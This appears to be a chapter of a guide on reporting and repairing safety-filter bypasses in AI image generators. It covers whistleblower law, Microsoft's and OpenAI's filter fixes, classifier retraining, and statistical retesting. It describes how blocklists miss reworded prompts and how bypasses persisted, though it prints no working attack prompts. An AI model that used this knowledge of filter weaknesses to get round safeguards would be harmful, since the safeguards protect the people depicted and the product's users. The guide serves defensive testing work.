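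The United States still had no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers in early November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the main proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it remained pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

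The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". According to Legal 500, the first term covers failures that could let someone steal or hack AI technology, or let a foreign entity acquire it, so a filter bypass would not normally count. The second term includes breaches of federal law related to AI and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Jones described DALL-E 3 as a public safety risk, so he might have had an argument under the second term, but a court could well decide that disturbing pictures were not the kind of danger Congress meant.

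A separate draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would also establish whistleblower protections, safety audits, and incident reporting. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft would override state laws on model development for three years, a provision critics oppose. The representatives were still collecting comments on the draft in June 2026.

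California has passed an AI safety law with whistleblower provisions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An employee in California should check whether the law covers both their job and the kind of risk they want to report, since working for an AI company may not be enough.

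Because protection is so patchy, an employee should talk to an independent lawyer before publishing anything, and preferably before the first written complaint. The company's legal department represents the company, not the employee. AIWI offers help finding free legal advice. The lawyer can also say which records the employee may lawfully keep, since copying confidential files to a personal account could give the company a separate reason to fire them.

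An employee who can show the failure in the public version of the product, using a personal account and following the rules on lawful testing, can report it without mentioning internal documents. Duties under the employment contract still apply, but this approach avoids one possible dispute over inside information and lets an outside witness repeat the test.

If the company tells an employee to delete a public post, the employee can ask for the demand and the reason in writing, and get legal advice on whether to comply. Jones deleted his letter after being promised an explanation, which he says never arrived. He kept the text and attached it to his letter to lawmakers seven weeks later.

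## Repairing a filter and checking the repair

After a company accepts a report of a filter bypass, the person who reported it should find out which repair the company chose and then test it, because the quickest repairs tend to leave most of the weakness in place.

| Repair | Who can make it | Likely speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block certain terms | Product vendor or model provider, each in its own text filter | Hours to days | Misses other wordings and refuses harmless requests |
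| Change a classifier's threshold | Whichever company configures the classifier | Hours to days | Catches more forbidden images only by blocking more harmless ones |
| Retrain a classifier | Usually the company that built it | Weeks or more | Needs new, correctly labelled examples |
| Steer the model away from a kind of image | Model provider | Weeks or more to build | Works only on images that a classifier recognises |
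| Withdraw the feature | Vendor for its own product, provider for every product | Hours to days | Takes the feature away from everyone |

These speeds are rough estimates, because companies rarely publish them. Microsoft did give a timeline for one change to the model itself. In January 2025, after complaints about a new version of DALL-E 3 called PR16, it decided to return Bing Image Creator to the previous version, PR13. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, called the process "very slow" and said that it had started over a week earlier and needed two to three more weeks, according to Windows Latest (2025). By that estimate, the rollback would take about a month. Training a better version would presumably take longer.

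A vendor can make some repairs without the model provider. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* explains how companies using OpenAI's models through Azure can add their own forbidden terms. An older preview of Azure's content-safety service also let customers train a filter for a category of their own. Microsoft's *Custom Category API private preview documentation* describes how to collect examples, train the filter on them, and test it on new content before using it. A vendor can't steer a model in this way unless the provider offers a control for it.

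A company can withdraw part of a product while it repairs a filter. In early 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making any pictures of people while it worked on the chatbot's inaccurate images of historical figures, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue*. Partial withdrawal suits a serious failure with a clear boundary, such as sexualised edits of uploaded photographs, because the company can switch off those edits while it builds a better repair that takes longer.

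### Blocking terms

In March 2024, Microsoft blocked several phrases in Copilot Designer within two days of Shane Jones's letters to its board and the FTC. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) lists "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, tried the phrases and got refusals that mentioned Microsoft's responsible-AI guidelines. The tool also began refusing requests for pictures of children and teenagers with assault rifles.

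None of the three phrases asks for anything forbidden. The complaint was that Copilot Designer added demons, drugs or violence that users hadn't requested, which makes these cases unsolicited harmful outputs. Microsoft stopped them by refusing the harmless requests, which probably left the model's tendency to draw such things unchanged. Someone who wanted an ordinary campaign poster now got no picture and a warning that further violations might lead to automatic suspension, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. The notice also invited users to report mistakes.

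The Decoder reported that images of violent car crashes and Disney characters still got through the filter. The Disney images are more discouraging, because Microsoft had already blocked some terms in its Bing image generator after a row over Disney-style images in November 2023. *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, records that change.

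Microsoft's December 2023 repair to block Josh McDuffie's prompt also worked only partly. The exact prompt stopped working, but after small changes to the wording, Image Creator still drew injured people and only sometimes displayed "Unsafe content detected". The new pictures were less bloody, but one printed by The Washington Post still showed Joe Biden with a gruesome neck wound. The Post's columnist had made it on 26 December, three weeks after Microsoft told him about the repair.

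Blocking more terms would have caught more variants, but it can also block harmless prompts, as Bing users had discovered earlier that year. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* found that Bing Image Creator refused "Julius Caesar petting a cat" and "Marcus Aurelius riding a unicorn". The tool accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" on their own, as well as Caligula, Nero and Commodus, whose histories are much more violent than that of Marcus Aurelius. Users had also complained of refusals for the American flag and geese.

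A filter that blocks a full name but allows the surname seems to be matching prompts against a list, though 404 Media offers other guesses, including that a burst of requests for the two Romans set off an abuse detector. Microsoft said it was taking a "measured approach" that might block prompts people did not perceive as harmful, and would tune the filter as feedback came in. That approach is defensible in the first weeks of a product, but it depends on people reporting refusals, and most people whose harmless prompts are blocked will presumably give up instead.

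### Thresholds and steering

An output classifier's threshold is the score at which the product blocks a picture. A stricter threshold catches more forbidden pictures but blocks more harmless ones. Because forbidden pictures are rare, the extra harmless pictures blocked can far outnumber the extra forbidden ones caught. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 pictures are forbidden, and a stricter threshold raises the share of them caught from 80% to 90% and the share of harmless pictures blocked from 1% to 3%. The product then catches 10 more forbidden pictures and blocks about 2,000 more harmless ones.

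That may be worth it for sexual images of real people but probably isn't for cartoon blood. A company can set a different threshold for each category, as Azure lets its customers do.

Steering avoids some of this loss because the user still gets a picture. In DALL-E 3's second attempt, the racy-image classifier influenced the picture while the model was still forming it from noise. This works very well for unsolicited harmful outputs, because someone who asked for a picnic still gets a picture of one. It doesn't help when the classifier misses a picture, since the second attempt never starts. OpenAI also planned to experiment with the thresholds because steering too strongly could make the pictures worse.

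### How OpenAI improved the DALL-E 3 classifier

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, while retraining can reduce both. The best public example is OpenAI's work on the racy-image classifier for DALL-E 3. OpenAI tested the classifier on 64 hard images that it should have blocked, many with only a small offensive area. It also tracked the false positive rate, the share of harmless images wrongly flagged, on a separate test set. The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

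| Change, added to those above it | Hard images caught | False positive rate on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1 of 64 (1.6%) | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 of 64 (10.9%) | 16.9% |
| Corrected labels | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 9.6% |
| More images with corrected labels | 31 of 64 (48.4%) | 10.6% |
| Cut-and-paste images | 41 of 64 (64.1%) | 10.4% |
| Three crops of each picture | 50 of 64 (78.1%) | 10.4% |

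OpenAI had at first labelled its training pictures by their prompts. Correcting those labels produced the largest gain, 17 images, and most of the fall in false positives. The share of racy images caught on the separate test set fell slightly, though, from 88.9% with the original classifier to 88.1% with the final one.

The cut-and-paste images were meant to teach the classifier to notice racy content that fills only a small part of a picture. OpenAI collected 100,000 racy and 100,000 harmless pictures, and kept those that an earlier version of the classifier had scored most clearly, so that few would be mislabeled. It then replaced a random region of each harmless picture, covering 20% of its area, with a racy picture. The classifier had to learn to flag the resulting images.

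Training on these pictures alone could have taught the classifier to detect the edges of a pasted patch rather than the content inside it, because every altered picture was offensive. OpenAI therefore made a second copy of each harmless picture and pasted another harmless picture into the same region, so that the two copies differed only in the content of the patch.

In the last step, OpenAI changed which parts of a finished picture the classifier scored. It had been scoring a single crop from the centre, which leaves out the edges of a wide or tall image. OpenAI switched to three crops (left, centre and right for a wide picture, or top, centre and bottom for a tall one) and used the highest of the three scores. With the original classifier, this raised the number of hard images caught from one to two. With the retrained classifier, it caught nine more. The original presumably gained less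 because it couldn't recognise a small offensive area even when a crop included it.

Using three crops left the false positive rate unchanged at 10.4%, which is a little suspicious. The highest of three scores can never be lower than the centre score, so some harmless pictures ought to have crossed the threshold. The simplest explanation is that the separate test set contained square pictures, for which all three crops are the same. If so, the figure does not measure how often the final classifier blocked harmless wide pictures.

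There were also only 64 hard images. The Wilson interval for 50 of 64 runs from about 67% to 86%, and OpenAI seems to have used the same images to judge every step, which may make the final result look better than it is. The small set was still useful, because on another set, apparently from OpenAI's early trial, the cut-and-paste step left the share caught unchanged at 92.5%. A company that looked only at that figure might have dropped the change, which caught ten more of the hard images.

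### Testing a repair from outside

A retest needs the original request, some variants of it and some harmless controls. The variants show whether the company repaired the weakness or only blocked one wording. Ideally the tester writes the variants before sending the report, runs them once, and withholds them until the company announces a repair, so that it can't tune its filter to those exact words. If people are already using the bypass to hurt someone, it is better to send the company everything at once and write new variants later, even though these will have no earlier results to compare with.

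The controls should include requests that the repair might break. If the company seems to have blocked a word, the tester should ask for a harmless picture whose description needs that word.

Suppose the tester who found the gory battle scenes in the invented Larkspur Sketch hears that Larkspur has repaired its filter, and gets these results:

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
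| Original request: forbidden image shown | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ten held-back variants, two attempts each: forbidden image shown | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Museum poster about the battle: refused | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The first row suggests that the repair worked on the original request. If the repair had changed nothing, all seven forbidden images would fall in the first 20 attempts only about 0.4% of the time. But the variants work almost as well as before, and Larkspur now refuses more posters (a rise this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time). Larkspur has probably blocked some of the words in the original request. The tester should reopen the case and send the variants and the poster results.

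A retest done before the rollout is finished can understate how well a repair works. When Ribas described the return to PR13, the older version was serving all of Bing's "Pro" users but only about 25% of the requests that used boosts (credits for faster generation). Two people could have typed the same prompt on the same day and reached different models. If Larkspur's repair worked perfectly but covered only a quarter of requests, the retest would show the bypass rate falling only from 35% to about 26%. The tester should ask whether the company has finished the rollout, and repeat the retest a few weeks later in case someone has undone the repair.

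### How many attempts a retest needs

If the bypass rate was low to begin with, a clean retest is weak evidence. Suppose the original request produced 3 forbidden images in 20 attempts before the repair and none in 20 afterwards. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would put all three in the first group if the repair had done nothing. There are 9,880 ways to choose 3 of the 40 attempts, and 1,140 of them use only the first 20:

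1,140 ÷ 9,880 ≈ 0.12

So a useless repair would look this good about 12% of the time, counting only changes for the better (a one-sided test). With 4 failures in 20 before the repair, the figure is 5.3%, and with 5 it is 2.4%. If there were only 3, the tester can still bring the figure below 5% with a longer retest of 33 attempts, all clean.

Showing that the rate has fallen is easier than showing that it is now low. As in a first test, solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 5% gives the number of clean attempts (n) needed to put the bypass rate (r) below a given level with 95% confidence:

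| Clean attempts in a row | Bypass rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If any of the 299 attempts produces a forbidden image, the tester needs 473 attempts in total, with no second failure. The company can run this test far more easily than an outsider because it can automate the requests and show reviewers only the pictures that a grader flags. A reporter can reasonably ask how many attempts the company made, and with how many wordings, before it closed the case. The number of wordings matters because 299 clean attempts with one wording provide very little evidence about another.

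Companies run into the same problem of small numbers. When OpenAI compared Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 in September 2026, the percentages for sexual content were consistent with a drop from four failures to one with the Sunburst version. OpenAI's test counts only prompts whose outcome changed. Even if every change is in the same direction, at least six are needed to reach the usual 5% significance level. A repair that removed all four failures and added none therefore could not have been statistically significant.

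Results for requests about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, however, were slightly worse. The percentages are consistent with six failures among 245 prompts with Images 2.0, seven with Sunburst and eight with Flare. OpenAI calls these minor regressions and correctly notes that they are not statistically significant, but they also don't prove that nothing got worse.

Filters are harder to measure when the model rarely makes forbidden images. When OpenAI first ran its 3,112 test prompts on Images 2.0 in thinking mode, the model made too few of these images for the company to estimate how many the filters would catch. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company ran the prompts again, for 6,944 images in all, to get enough forbidden images for an estimate.

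### When the company replaces the model

Sometimes a company replaces the model before it has repaired the filter. Bing Image Creator, the subject of McDuffie's report, is now a different system. In November 2025, users could choose between DALL-E 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Microsoft model, according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). By July 2026, the system was "100% in-house by default", according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash*. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft non usa più i modelli di OpenAI per le immagini AI*, an Italian news report, adds that Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 also replaced OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in PowerPoint, cutting computing costs by up to 84%.

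Reporting a new bypass in Bing Image Creator is now simpler because Microsoft is both the model provider and the product vendor, so it can't send the reporter to OpenAI. The words "by default" may allow for other models in some settings, so a report should still name the model whenever the product shows it.

Old reports are harder to deal with, because nobody can reproduce a DALL-E 3 bypass in a product that no longer runs DALL-E 3. A company may close such a report as out of date, but the weakness may remain, depending on where it was. If the old model tended to sexualise women in harmless scenes, the new one may or may not do the same. But if the vendor's text filter missed visual synonyms and the vendor put the same filter in front of the new model, the weakness is probably still there.

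Before closing such a report, the company should run the old request, its variants and its controls on the new model. If a forbidden image appears, the company should open a new case that refers to the old one. If none appears, it can close the case as "not reproduced in 60 attempts on the new model", which is more useful than "fixed" because the next person can see how thoroughly the new model was tested.

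Programmers call this a regression test. They keep one for every fault they have repaired and run them all whenever the software changes, in case an old fault comes back. Image filters need the same tests, particularly since an upgrade can change the filtering unintentionally. When Bing moved to PR16, users complained mainly about picture quality, but some also said that refusals had become stricter, according to Windows Central. Complaints alone don't establish that, but rerunning a set of harmless controls with results from before the upgrade could have shown in an afternoon whether it was true.

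The comparison is possible only while both models are running. For gpt-image-2, OpenAI gave vendors three months' notice. It advises them to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. The advice does not cover refusals or forbidden images, so a vendor that follows it exactly could switch models without testing any filters.

Using a dated version of a model keeps the model constant between a test and a retest. The filters may still change, since OpenAI can presumably update them separately, so the log still needs the date of every attempt.

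Vendors should keep the tests in ordinary files that don't depend on the model provider. OpenAI's tool for storing and running such evaluations is already read-only, and the company plans to shut it down on 30 November 2026, the day before it retires gpt-image-1.5. A vendor that kept its only copy there could lose its record of past failures just as it needs to test a new model.

The file for each past failure needs to include the request, the policy sentence it broke, the expected outcome, the matching controls and the latest results with the model's version. A prompt that got past DALL-E 3's filters may still work on its successors or on another company's generator, so these files need the same encryption and restricted access as a new report, however old the model is.
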